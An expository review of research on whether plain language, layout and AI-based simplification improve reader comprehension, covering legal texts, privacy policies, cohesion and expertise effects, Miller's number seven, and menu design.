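> The lessee (which expression shall include any person residing at the premises with the consent of the lessor) shall upon termination of the tenancy remove all chattels, make good any damage and surrender the keys.

The first revision changes only the syntax. It moves the definition into its own sentence and puts the time at the beginning:

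> Upon termination of the tenancy the lessee shall remove all chattels, make good any damage and surrender the keys. The expression "lessee" shall include any person residing at the premises with the consent of the lessor.

The second changes the vocabulary:

> At the end of the tenancy, the tenant must remove all belongings, repair any damage and return the keys. "Tenant" includes anyone living in the property with the landlord's permission.

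The third keeps those words and changes the layout:

> At the end of the tenancy the tenant must:
>
> - remove all belongings
> - repair any damage
> - return the keys
>
> "Tenant" includes anyone living in the property with the landlord's permission.

In the original, 16 words separate "the lessee" from "shall", so the reader has to remember who the sentence is about while working through a definition. The new syntax removes that burden, and the new vocabulary helps readers who don't know what chattels are. The list may make the three duties easier to find and remember, as lists of separate items did in the experiments on medicine labels and leaflets. But none of the revisions makes clear whether a faded carpet counts as damage, and a lodger might still be surprised to be responsible for repairs.

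### Jury instructions

Judges traditionally read jury instructions aloud, so a rewrite can help jurors only through its wording. In *Making Legal Language Understandable* (1979), Robert and Veda Charrow reported what The Jury Expert (2015) calls the first empirical psycholinguistic study of standard jury instructions. They played recorded instructions to people called for jury service and asked them to paraphrase each one. They then rewrote the instructions to remove the grammar and vocabulary that seemed to cause trouble. People paraphrased the new versions better, though still far from perfectly.

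California later rewrote its civil jury instructions. Jurors used to hear that "innocent misrecollection is not uncommon". *Tackling Legalese* (2014) gives the wording adopted in 2003: "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember." This replaces a rare noun with familiar verbs and drops the double negative. It would work equally well printed or read aloud.

*Improving the Ability of Jurors to Comprehend and Apply Criminal Jury Instructions* (1982) attributes misunderstanding to the manner of presentation as well as to syntax and unfamiliar legal terms. Jurors given a printed copy could reread an instruction, and headings could help them find it.

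According to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, mock jurors typically understand only 50 to 70 per cent of their instructions. The figure depends partly on the test, because people who paraphrase an instruction may understand more than they express, while those who answer multiple-choice questions can get some right by guessing. This makes it hard to compare gains measured with different kinds of test.

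### Contracts

Masson and Waldron (1994), in *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, redrafted standard contracts in three stages. They first removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms, then simplified the words and sentence structure, and finally defined legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. People without legal training paraphrased the contracts and answered questions about them.

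Simpler words and sentences reliably improved comprehension. Masson and Waldron do not report a reliable gain from the other two stages, which suggests deleting a few words like "hereinafter" does little by itself. Even after redrafting, people understood very little of the contracts. Their mistakes suggested they had trouble with the legal concepts themselves, some of which conflicted with what they already believed.

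When two friends rent a flat together and one moves out, a common kind of lease lets the landlord demand all the rent from either of them. Many people would assume that the friend who stays owes only half, and a reader who is sure of this may misread the rule even when it is written in short, familiar words. Putting the rule in a bullet wouldn't correct that belief, but an example with actual sums of money might.

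Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tried to find out which features of legal prose make it hard to understand. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, they first compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspaper articles, film scripts, academic papers and other texts to find features that were unusually common in legal writing. They then asked non-lawyers to read legal passages, either in their original form or with certain features changed but the meaning kept, and tested how well the readers understood and recalled the content.

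The most harmful feature was *center-embedding*, or putting one clause in the middle of another, as in the first version of the lease clause. One of the researchers' examples interrupts a sentence about tax on severance pay to define "Total Payments". Their revision defines the term after the sentence ends. Uncommon words also did some harm, and people did better with "tenant" and "landlord" than with "lessee" and "lessor".

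The passive voice made no difference, although plain-language guides often warn against it. Unusual capital letters, the feature closest to formatting, made no difference either. Some laws require capitals in contracts to make certain provisions conspicuous. Capitals may still do this, since people can notice a warning without understanding the whole contract any better. But the result doesn't support the idea that changing how a clause looks will make up for convoluted syntax.

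The same research group reports a similar result in *What did I sign?*, an experiment on contracts. Participants remembered and understood less of the contracts written in legal language than of those in plain English, and center-embedding impaired recall more than passive voice did. People with more language experience understood the contracts better but did not remember them better. They also seemed to gain about as much from plain English as everyone else.

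MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that non-lawyers in a 2022 study could typically recall about 38 per cent of a legal document and 45 to 50 per cent of a plain-English version. In a later study, lawyers recalled about 45 per cent of the legal version and just over 50 per cent of the plain one. Plain English thus brought non-lawyers roughly to the level of lawyers reading legal prose, though they still failed to recall at least half of the content.

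The later study tested 105 US attorneys, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. It also found that lawyers preferred the plain versions and considered them just as enforceable. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a specialist in contract drafting objects that the legal passages in this study were exaggerated legalese. If so, rewriting an ordinary contract would probably help less, but the finding that some features do more harm than others would still hold.

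### Text simplified by a language model

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on whether a language model can do the rewriting. The researchers used Google's Gemini models to simplify 31 short texts while losing as little information as possible. One model rewrote the text, and others scored the result for readability and checked it for missing, added or distorted claims. The researchers used these scores to improve the instructions over 824 rounds.

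The researchers report 4,563 participants, but their counts by subject add up to 4,813. Each person read texts on one subject they had no educational background in and answered two multiple-choice questions about each text. The researchers randomly assigned people to read the original, the simplified version or both, and either left the text on screen during the questions or removed it. They wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions.

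When people could see the text while answering, they got 48.2 per cent of the questions right with the simplified version and 44.3 per cent with the original, a difference of about one more correct answer for every 26 questions. The table shows the gains Guidroz and colleagues report for particular subjects.

| Subject | Gain with the text available (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Biomedical research articles | 14.6 |
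| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| All six subjects | 3.9 |

The other two subjects were biology and literature. All four gains in the table are close to the overall average or well above it, so simplification probably didn't help readers of biology and literature on average, and may have lowered their scores by a point or two. When people could no longer see the text, scores fell by up to nine points in both groups, but the overall advantage of simplification stayed at about four points.

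The texts that Guidroz and colleagues print are ordinary paragraphs both before and after simplification, so bullets and bold can't explain the gain. The model also added definitions, so simpler grammar isn't the whole explanation either. The largest improvement, 38 percentage points, was on a question about what happens to the lungs in a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The correct answer mentioned scarring. The original text called this "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the simplified one explained that fibrosis is scarring. Readers who didn't know the word "fibrosis" had little chance of answering correctly from the original, and headings wouldn't have helped them.

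One of the five law texts was a rental agreement in which tenants promise to fulfil their obligations "in every respect". In the simplified version, they agree "to do what they are supposed to do". The simplified wording is easier to read but vaguer, and a tenant in a dispute might want the original. People did worse on some questions after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was chance or distorted information.

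People also felt more confident with the simplified texts, by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, and found the questions easier, by 0.33 points. Confidence rose even in biology and literature, where accuracy apparently didn't improve. The participants were paid survey-takers with little reason to study the texts closely. A tenant about to sign a real lease might gain more from a clearer version, or might gain less because they could understand the original by reading it twice.

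A smaller study of medical texts found the same mismatch between how easy a text seemed and how much people learned from it. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, people rated simplified texts as easier, but on four of the five true-or-false questions they answered after reading, scores did not differ reliably between the simplified and original texts. On the fifth, readers of the simplified text scored 78 per cent against 52, but they had been ahead by the same 26 points before reading, so the text can hardly have caused the difference. A multiple-choice question gave better support for simplification, with 57 per cent correct against 37.

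### Privacy policies in five formats

Privacy policies are a good test of format because companies need them to be legally complete, which limits how far a writer can simplify the wording. Méndez and Such (2026), in *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, compared five ways of presenting the policies of OpenAI (about 2,900 words) and TikTok (about 6,500 words):

- the official policy page, unaltered
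- a "scrollytelling" page, which displayed the full policy beside an animated explanation that advanced as the reader scrolled and ended in an interactive graphic
- the interactive graphic without the animated explanation
- a table modelled on the nutrition labels on food, with types of data in the rows and their uses in the columns
- the same table with a link to the full policy

The researchers recruited 600 adults in the UK and analysed the answers of 454, after excluding people who failed attention checks or seemed to answer at random. Each person explored one policy in one format for at least 90 seconds. They then judged eight statements true or false while consulting the policy, so guessing would give an average score of 50 per cent. Four statements were about facts, and four required interpretation, such as whether law enforcement agencies can access all of a user's data.

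| | Official page | Scrollytelling | Interactive graphic | Nutrition label | Label with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 74% | 76% | 73% | 78% | 76% |
| Time on the questions (seconds) | 245 | 239 | 328 | 279 | 281 |
| Mental effort (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Perceived clarity (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

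Format had a much clearer effect on people's experience than on their accuracy. Participants found every alternative clearer, more engaging and less tiring than the official page, but the best and worst formats for accuracy were only about five percentage points apart, or less than half a question out of eight. Only the nutrition label without the link led to significantly more correct answers than scrollytelling, and that difference would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons Méndez and Such made between scrollytelling and the other formats. Their figures also conflict on whether scrollytelling or the official page led to more correct answers, though the difference was not significant either way.

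The formats didn't save time on the questions either. People with the interactive graphic took about 83 seconds longer than those with the official page and didn't answer more accurately. People with the nutrition labels were also somewhat slower on average, but this could be due to chance. In earlier studies, people found facts faster in such labels than in a long text. The result here may differ because people had to hover over the label's cells to read the relevant extracts. The times leave out the initial exploration, so they don't measure how long people needed to learn about a policy from scratch.

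Like the comparison of leases, this experiment can't isolate the effect of layout. The label sorted the information into categories, scrollytelling added explanations and pictures, and the policies on the official page already had section headings. The results still suggest that a more attractive format won't necessarily help people understand a privacy policy, even when they find the format much clearer.

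### Official advice and reported savings

The *Design for understanding* page of the US government's plain-language guidance recommends lists for steps, requirements, conditions and exceptions. It gives several benefits, such as helping readers skim and see the order of events, but cites no studies. The experiments on lists support part of this advice, but Wright and Reid's results favour tables and flow charts for rules with several conditions.

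The guidance also includes a before-and-after example about permits for drilling wells. The original sentence requires each application to contain "a detailed statement" and then names five kinds of information. The revision addresses the applicant directly and puts the five items in bullets. A list suits these items, but the revision also shortens the introduction and drops the request for a detailed statement. If applicants made fewer mistakes with the revision, the bullets might be only part of the reason. Without the request for a detailed statement, some applicants might also provide less detail than the agency needs.

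Two of the page's cautions are better supported than its general case for lists. The first, not to overuse lists or draw attention to trivial matters, fits the evidence that too much highlighting stops any of it from standing out. The second, always to introduce a list with a sentence, fits Campbell's results for bullets under an opening sentence.

Advocates of plain language also argue that it saves money. *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1994) contends that the costs of unclear documents "must be enormous" and points to efforts to measure them. A drop in phone calls after an agency rewrites a letter doesn't show how many calls the rewrite prevented, although confusing letters plausibly do lead to calls, mistakes and late payments. The agency may have sent fewer letters that year, changed the rules or made its phone number harder to find. Agencies are also more likely to rewrite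 a letter after an unusually bad year, and calls would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

Fewer calls don't always mean better understanding, because some people who confidently misread a letter won't call to check. In a fair trial, the agency would send the old and new letters to randomly chosen groups over the same period, then count correct forms and payments as well as calls. To find out what the layout contributed, it would also need to send a third group the new wording in ordinary paragraphs.

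## Readers who know the subject and readers who do not

A medical text that explains fibrosis as scarring helps readers who don't know the word and tells other readers nothing new. Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues (1996) argued in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* that making a text more explicit can even reduce knowledgeable readers' understanding. In their experiment, students who knew little about a subject understood it better from an explicit text, but students who knew more understood it better from a text with gaps.

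The explicit text differed from the other in much more than its layout, and most later research also concerns explanation or teaching methods rather than layout. This evidence therefore does not establish that formatting helps beginners and hinders experts.

### Gaps that make readers think

McNamara and colleagues wrote four versions of a text about heart disease. They varied how clearly each sentence connected with the next and, separately, how clearly each paragraph connected with the overall subject. Felicelli (2011), in *ENG 574*, a university course blog, reports that they connected the sentences by replacing pronouns with nouns, adding connecting words, relating unfamiliar ideas to familiar ones, and using consistent terms, so that "person" and "cases" became "baby" or "babies". Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, report that McNamara's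 team connected the paragraphs by adding headings and statements that tied each paragraph to the main topic.

The 56 school students wrote down what they remembered, sorted key words into groups and answered questions. They could answer some questions from a single sentence of the text, while others required them to connect several sentences, add outside knowledge or solve a new problem.

Knowledgeable students did better with the less explicit text when they had to connect sentences, solve problems or sort key words. Students with little knowledge needed the explicit text to do well on the same tasks. McNamara and colleagues regarded free recall and the single-sentence questions as tests of superficial understanding, and concluded that filling gaps mainly improved deeper understanding.

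Their explanation is that a gap in the text helps readers who can fill it, because they have to connect the text to what they already know. If the radiator advice didn't mention that the pressure falls, a plumber would have to work out why the boiler gauge needs checking, which a beginner couldn't do.

Two other studies fit this account. Voss and Silfies (1996), in *Learning from History Text*, found that how much people learned from a text that didn't spell out causes depended on their prior knowledge. When an expanded text stated the causes, learning depended on reading skill instead. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, found that the quality of readers' explanations to themselves was generally more closely related to comprehension when the text had fewer connections between sentences, even after allowing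 for prior knowledge. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if good explanations fill gaps in the text.

The original experiment had only 56 students and four versions of the text, so about 14 students read each version. If they were split evenly by knowledge, each version had about seven knowledgeable readers. Results from groups this small can easily change in the next experiment. Long and colleagues point out that tests of deeper understanding produced three different patterns across McNamara's studies. Sometimes explicitness had no effect, sometimes gaps helped knowledgeable readers and made no difference to the others, and sometimes gaps helped knowledgeable readers while explicit text helped the others.

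The comparison may also be unfair to beginners. If a text leaves out a fact that they need and cannot work out, their low scores reflect the missing fact and are weak evidence of how explicit a text should be when it includes all the facts.

Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) suggests that educational authors might use fewer words such as "therefore", so that students draw the connections themselves. It also advises authors to consider what their readers know. This matters because the students who knew little in McNamara and colleagues' experiment were the ones who needed the connections stated.

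### Skilled readers don't need the gaps

The *reverse cohesion effect* is psychologists' term for the advantage that a less explicit text gives knowledgeable readers. Cohesion is how fully a text spells out the relations between its words and ideas.

In 2007, O'Reilly and McNamara tested whether the effect also depends on reading skill. They gave 143 college students one of two versions of a biology text about cell division, one more cohesive than the other, then asked questions that tested stated facts or required connecting sentences. Among students who knew the subject, less skilled readers did better with the less cohesive text, while skilled readers did better with the more cohesive one.

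This makes sense if skilled readers think actively about any text. An explicit text gives them more to work with, while less skilled readers may read it passively unless a gap makes them stop. On this account, explicit writing removes only one thing that might prompt knowledgeable people to think, and doesn't necessarily stop them from thinking.

The details fit the 1996 theory less well. The theory predicts that gaps help mainly with deeper understanding, but in the 2007 experiment they helped only on questions about stated facts. Students with little knowledge benefited from the cohesive text on questions that required connections, but not on factual ones. In both experiments the best text depended on the reader, but their results differ on which kind of understanding the text affects.

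A more recent preprint, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect*, reports preliminary analyses in which prior knowledge had a robust effect on comprehension and cohesion had no overall effect. This doesn't refute the reverse cohesion effect, because cohesion could help some readers and hinder others, leaving no effect on average. The results do suggest that readers' prior knowledge can matter more than how fully a text connects its ideas.

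### Expertise reversal

Researchers on teaching methods have found a broader pattern called *expertise reversal*. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes how techniques that reduce the load on beginners' working memory lose their value, or even do harm, when learners know more.

The usual explanation is that experts already have in long-term memory how the facts fit together, while beginners must hold each new fact in mind separately and can easily be overloaded. Guidance on how the facts fit together frees some of a beginner's mental capacity. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of a paper by Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and Sweller, explains that experts must still process this guidance even though they don't need it, which takes up working memory and may distract them.

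McNamara argues that an explicit text harms knowledgeable readers' understanding because it gives them too little to do, whereas Kalyuga argues that unnecessary guidance gives them too much to process. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by measuring mental effort. If experts understood less from the explicit text, lower effort would favour McNamara's explanation and higher effort would favour Kalyuga's.

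The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports the main results:

| Learners | Effect of more support compared with less |
|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | *d* = 0.505 |
| High prior knowledge | *d* = −0.428 |

In a class of 100 beginners with little support, more support would move the average student from 50th place to about 31st. In a class of 100 knowledgeable students, it would drop the average student to about 67th. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in language and humanities subjects. Learning & the Brain also notes that knowledge and support are both matters of degree, so the figures don't give teachers a cutoff for either.

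These effects are sizeable in both directions, which makes expertise reversal much harder to dismiss as an accident of small experiments. But "support" here means teaching that guides students closely, so the second figure doesn't measure how much headings harm experts. Headings don't explain how to solve a problem step by step, and experts can read them at a glance.

How a study tests its readers also matters, because recall can be a poor guide to expertise. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* describes research in which less experienced medical students sometimes recalled specific cases better than seasoned practitioners did. So an expert who remembers less of a formatted text hasn't necessarily understood less of it.

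### Headings with and without explanation

Vidal-Abarca and Sanjosé (1998) came closer to separating layout from explanation in an experiment with 67 Spanish tenth-graders. Their paper, *Levels of Comprehension of Scientific Prose*, describes four versions of a physics text about models of the atom. The original had 1,328 words.

One revision made the text's structure clearer. The researchers wrote more informative headings, added summaries, put some conclusions in bold, restated earlier ideas where readers needed them, and reordered some passages. These changes added 338 words, about two-thirds of them in the headings and summaries.

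Another revision kept the original structure and added 304 words of explanation. Some of the explanation supplied missing steps in an argument. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had fired particles at gold and concluded from their paths that atoms are mostly empty space. The revision added that this follows only if the gold atoms are packed together, because otherwise the particles could have passed between them. It also added familiar images, such as a dried pea in the middle of a football stadium to represent an atom's nucleus.

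The fourth version combined both sets of changes. Students had 20 minutes to read the text before recalling it. A few days later, they got the text back, identified its main ideas, and answered five questions that applied the information to new situations. The table gives the average scores.

| | Original | Clearer structure | Added explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ideas identified | 8.35 | 14.00 | 11.78 | 15.12 |
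| Main points recalled (out of 27) | 5.71 | 9.80 | 9.50 | 15.71 |
| Details recalled (out of 48) | 3.36 | 3.53 | 4.42 | 5.71 |
| New problems (out of 5) | 1.71 | 2.35 | 2.14 | 4.00 |

Clearer structure reliably helped students identify the main ideas. On the new problems, neither clearer structure nor added explanation alone reliably beat the original, but the version with both beat all the others. Vidal-Abarca and Sanjosé argue that students need an organised set of ideas from the text before they can connect an explanation to it.

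The clearer structure raised problem scores by 0.64 points without the extra explanation and by 1.86 points with it, which suggests that headings help more when the text beneath them explains the subject properly. The smaller gain is an effect size of about 0.5, plus or minus about 0.7, so the experiment doesn't show that structure alone is useless for solving problems.

Even the version with clearer structure didn't test layout alone, because restating an idea and reordering an argument can help readers even without special formatting. The experiment also can't show how experts would respond, because none of the students had studied atomic models and the researchers used their test of prior knowledge only to adjust the scores.

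Younger readers may need explanation even more. In *Comprehension challenges in the fourth grade*, McNamara and colleagues concluded that adding cues to how ideas connect, without explanatory information, was unlikely to be enough for young readers to understand challenging texts.

### Signals that link text and pictures

Some research examines how purely visual signals work for readers with different amounts of knowledge, but these signals link text to pictures. For example, a textbook might print the words "left ventricle" in blue and colour that part of the heart blue in the diagram beside them. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel combined experiments on such links in a 2016 meta-analysis. They identified 1,060 potentially relevant articles and included 27 studies, with 45 comparisons and 2,464 participants.

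Richter (2019), in *Data for meta-analysis*, reports an average effect of *r* = 0.17 on comprehension and transfer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.22. The correlation *r* is another measure of effect size, and this value corresponds to a *d* of about 0.35, close to what Schneider and colleagues found for the effect of signals in general on transfer.

The effect of signals depended on prior knowledge, and the evidence for them was strongest for learners who knew little. *How the Poor Get Richer* (Richter, Wehrle and Scheiter, 2021) later extended the research to text with graphs. In that experiment, signals again helped students with low prior knowledge but not those with high.

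This evidence supports headings only indirectly. Matching colours help readers find the part of the picture that a sentence describes, though knowledgeable readers may already know where to look. A heading above a paragraph doesn't help with that search. A signal can also fail to help knowledgeable readers without harming them.

### Does formatting help beginners and hinder experts?

Some evidence suggests that formatting helps beginners more than experts. Signals that link text to pictures help beginners most, and in the Lorches' experiment, headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. But a heading that works by reminding readers of what they know, such as "Diffuse interstitial fibrosis", would help a doctor more than a patient.

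The claim about experts is much weaker. The evidence of harm comes from texts with added connections and explanations or from more closely guided teaching, and the proposed causes don't apply well to layout. A plumber who reads the heading "Air in the system" still has to work out how air, water and pressure are related, so the heading removes little useful thinking. It is also too short to use up much working memory. A long explanation under the heading could cause either problem, though the heading may help the plumber decide to skip it.

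Short bullets without connecting words are a less explicit text in McNamara and colleagues' terms, so they may suit knowledgeable readers better than beginners. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments tested such bullets.

To test whether the effect of formatting depends on what readers already know, an experimenter could give beginners and experts the same explanation as paragraphs, as full sentences under headings, and as short bullets without the connecting words. Suppose headings raised beginners' scores by 0.35 standard deviations and didn't help experts at all. Just comparing the paragraphs with the headings would take about 1,000 readers, half of them experts, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference between the two groups.

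## The number seven and the length of lists

Some writing guides limit a list to about seven items because people can supposedly hold only about seven things in mind. In *Section 5.1 Break up text into “chunks” and short lists*, ODPHP asks writers of health websites to split any list of more than seven items into shorter lists with subheadings.

The number seven comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller about how well people identify single sounds, tastes and sights, and how many items they can repeat straight after hearing them. The article sets no limit on the length of a written list. Information Mapping's *Writing for the Web* describes how Robert Horn took from Miller the principle that writers should present information in chunks of seven items, plus or minus two. Horn created the Information Mapping method that Kools and colleagues later tested.

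### Miller's two limits

Miller (1956) begins *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* by reviewing experiments on *absolute judgement*, which means identifying one stimulus with no other present for comparison. In an experiment by Pollack, people heard one tone at a time and had to name the number assigned to it. They never confused the tones when there were only two or three, and rarely did with four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

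Miller expressed this limit in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and each further bit doubles the number of alternatives. Pollack's listeners gave answers that carried at most about 2.5 bits, however many tones he used, so they could reliably tell apart about six pitches (2^2.5 is about 5.7). In similar experiments, people could distinguish about five levels of loudness, four strengths of salt water, and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line.

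This limit applies to stimuli that differ in only one respect. When Pollack and Ficks varied tones in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could distinguish about 150 of them. Miller suggested that people can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words because these also differ in many ways. The items in a written list are words, so a reader can easily tell more than seven apart.

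The second limit is the *span of immediate memory*, the number of items a person can repeat straight after one presentation. It is about seven for many kinds of material. In an experiment by Hayes, people repeated about five words chosen at random from a set of 1,000. They should have managed only two or three if the two limits had the same cause, as Miller at first suspected, because memory would then also hold a fixed number of bits. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, at about 3.3 bits each, while each of these words carries about 10.

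Miller concluded that the amount of information limits judgement, whereas the number of items, which he called *chunks*, limits memory. The two limits therefore have different causes, even though both are near seven. He suspected that the many famous sevens, such as the seven seas and the seven days of the week, were only "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

### How letters become chunks

A familiar group of items can count as a single chunk. Here are 12 letters:

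> P D F B B C U S A D V D

Most people could not repeat the letters PDFBBCUSADVD after hearing them once. But someone who notices that they spell PDF, BBC, USA and DVD has only four things to remember. Miller called this process *recoding* and thought it mattered much more than the number seven.

He illustrated it with strings of ones and zeros. People can repeat about nine of these, but a person who learns a numeral for every group of three can turn 101 000 100 111 001 110 into the six digits 504716. Sidney Smith trained himself in such schemes until he could repeat about 40 ones and zeros without a mistake. Twenty other people who studied a scheme for five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than Miller and Smith had expected, probably because they lost part of the next group while working out each translation.

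Layout can help a reader see chunks. For example, a writer can print the letters PDFBBCUSADVD as PDF BBC USA DVD. Printing them as PD FBB CUS ADVD also makes four groups but hides the abbreviations. Neither version would help much if the reader had never seen the abbreviations before.

### Cowan's lower estimate

Later researchers found that people often hold fewer than seven chunks. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan treated Miller's figure as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. He argued from a wide range of experiments that the real limit is three to five chunks.

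The lower figure holds when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger chunks. Experimenters can prevent this by showing the items very briefly or by having people repeat a word aloud while they look. Otherwise, someone who repeats seven digits may be remembering three or four groups. Cowan suggests that the limit is on how much a person can attend to at once, and that other temporary stores can hold more but lose it with time. Some researchers doubt that short-term memory needs a separate explanation.

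The limit on working memory matters when a reader has to connect ideas, such as an essay's main claim, the point of the previous paragraph and a fact from the current one. The number of bullets has little to do with how many ideas a reader must connect. A packing list can have 30 items because none of them depends on the others, while three bullets can be too many if understanding the third requires remembering the first two and a definition on the previous page.

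### When the list stays in view

In 1998 Mark Halpern, who edited technical documents, wrote to Miller because his director had limited lists to seven items, or nine at most. Miller replied that nothing in his article required Moses to discard any of the ten commandments, and that neither of his limits had anything to do with a person's "capacity to comprehend printed text". Both letters appear in the comments below Tufte's (2003) essay *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, which criticises rules like the director's.

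Miller recalled an earlier case in which landscape architects had used his article to get local laws passed that limited the number of items on a billboard. The laws hurt small motels, which needed to advertise their hot water and colour televisions, while everyone already knew what the big chains offered.

In a test of memory span, people can no longer see or hear the items when they answer. A printed list stays on the page, so a reader who forgets the third item can look again. Choosing from a list also requires much less memory than reciting it. Someone checking whether a diet sheet allows cheese has to remember only the word "cheese" while looking down the page. In *Your navigation menu doesn't need Miller's 7±2 rule*, Walter makes the same point about website menus, where people recognise the option they want rather than recall it.

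The memory limit does apply when people can't refer back to the list. A caller listening to a recorded menu has to remember the earlier options while hearing the later ones, and a cook who reads a recipe in one room and follows it in another may forget a step.

Designers have partly abandoned the rule. The comments on Tufte's essay quote two editions of a well-known handbook on organising websites. The 1998 edition recommended the seven-plus-or-minus-two rule, but the 2002 edition did not, on the grounds that the ability to scan a page matters more than short-term memory. Laws of UX's *Miller's Law* still gives seven as the average capacity of working memory, but warns designers not to use that number to justify unnecessary limits.

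### Broad and deep menus

Some experiments on computer menus seemed to support the number seven. Larson and Czerwinski review several of them in *Web Page Design*. In 1981 D. P. Miller, who is not the George Miller associated with the number seven, arranged 64 items in four ways, from six levels of menus with two options each to a single menu of all 64. People were fastest and made the fewest mistakes with two levels of eight options, and he noted that eight was within George Miller's range.

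A calculation gives the same result without assuming any limit on memory. Suppose people read down a menu until they reach the right option, taking half a second to read each option and one second to select the right one. In a menu of eight, they will read 4.5 options on average.

| Levels | Options in each menu | Options read in total | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 10.5 |
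| 3 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 64 | 32.5 | 17.25 |

Menus of eight do best here because they balance reading time against selection time. *Modeling Information Navigation* (Miller and Remington, 2004) cites a more thorough analysis of this kind by Lee and MacGregor, in which the best number of options was between 4 and 13, depending on how fast people read and press keys.

The single menu becomes the fastest arrangement in the table if it groups its 64 options under eight headings. People can read down the headings and then down one group, so they read nine lines on average and select once, which takes 5.5 seconds. Snowberry and colleagues found such an advantage in 1983 when they sorted the 64 options into categories. People were faster and more accurate with the single menu than with the deeper ones. Their memory span did not predict how well they did with any of the menus.

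Larson and Czerwinski then ran their own experiment at Microsoft in 1998. They had noticed that novices made more errors on websites with many top-level links, and they suspected that short-term memory was the reason (Czerwinski and Larson, *Cognition and the Web*, 2002). They built three websites, each with 512 entries from the encyclopedia Encarta. One had three levels with eight links per page, another had 16 categories of 32 entries, and the last had 32 categories of 16. Nineteen experienced web users each searched for eight entries on every site. A lostness score measured how far they strayed from the shortest route, and a score above 0.5 counted as lost.

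| | 8 × 8 × 8 | 16 × 32 | 32 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average search time (seconds) | 58 | 36 | 46 |
| Searches abandoned after five minutes | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Lostness score | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| People who ranked it best | 6 | 2 | 11 |

People reliably took longest to search the site that followed the rule of seven. The ten-second difference between the other two sites could be due to chance. A person who made no wrong turns would see 24 links on the rule-of-seven site and 48 on either of the others, so people searched faster when they had twice as many links to look at.

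Much of the difference came from abandoned searches, which Larson and Czerwinski counted as five minutes each. The nine on the deep site account for about 18 seconds of its 58-second average. Without abandoned searches, the averages would be about 43 seconds for the deep site and 32 and 41 for the other two. The deep site's top-level labels were also vaguer. To find "Cactus", people had to choose "Life Sciences" and then "Plants", while the other sites had "Plants" on the first page.

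The experiment also can't show how much of the delay came from the extra level and how much from its labels. The three sites shared only 128 of their 512 entries, and an editor chose the categories without testing them on users.

Larson and Czerwinski also measured each participant's memory span. People with longer spans tended to be faster on the two broader sites (correlations of −0.35 and −0.31) but not on the deep one. Larson and Czerwinski took this as a sign that more links place greater demands on memory. But both correlations could be due to chance, because with only 19 people a correlation has to reach about 0.46 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

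Miller and Remington wanted to know why menus of eight had done well in 1981 and badly in 1998. They wrote a program to simulate a person moving through a website, and varied how reliably the website's labels pointed to the right page. The simulation matched the older menu experiments when the labels were very reliable, and Larson and Czerwinski's results when the labels were less reliable. This fits what people did in the experiments, where they chose a wrong option less than 1 per cent of the time in 1981 but often had to backtrack in 1998.

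These experiments measured how fast people find an item, and readers of a printed list don't have to click through levels. The results still suggest a better basis for ODPHP's advice. Subheadings can make a long, mixed list quicker to search. They would add little to an alphabetical list of 50 countries, where readers already know roughly where to look, and nothing changes at the eighth item of either list.

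### What dividing a lesson achieves

Dividing material into parts has better support than any particular number of parts, but most of the evidence comes from multimedia lessons such as narrated animations. In these experiments, some people see a lesson without a break, while others see it in meaningful segments and usually decide when to start the next one. A 2019 meta-analysis combined 56 such investigations, with 88 comparisons.

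Segmenting improved retention (memory for the lesson) and transfer, with small to medium effects. It also reduced the overall load on learners and made the lessons take longer. All four effects appeared even when the lesson paused automatically, so learners' control over when to continue can't be the whole explanation.

As with marked text, some of the gain may come from learners spending longer on the material. The divisions may also help by showing them which pieces of information belong together. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving people the same extra time in pauses at arbitrary points in the lesson.

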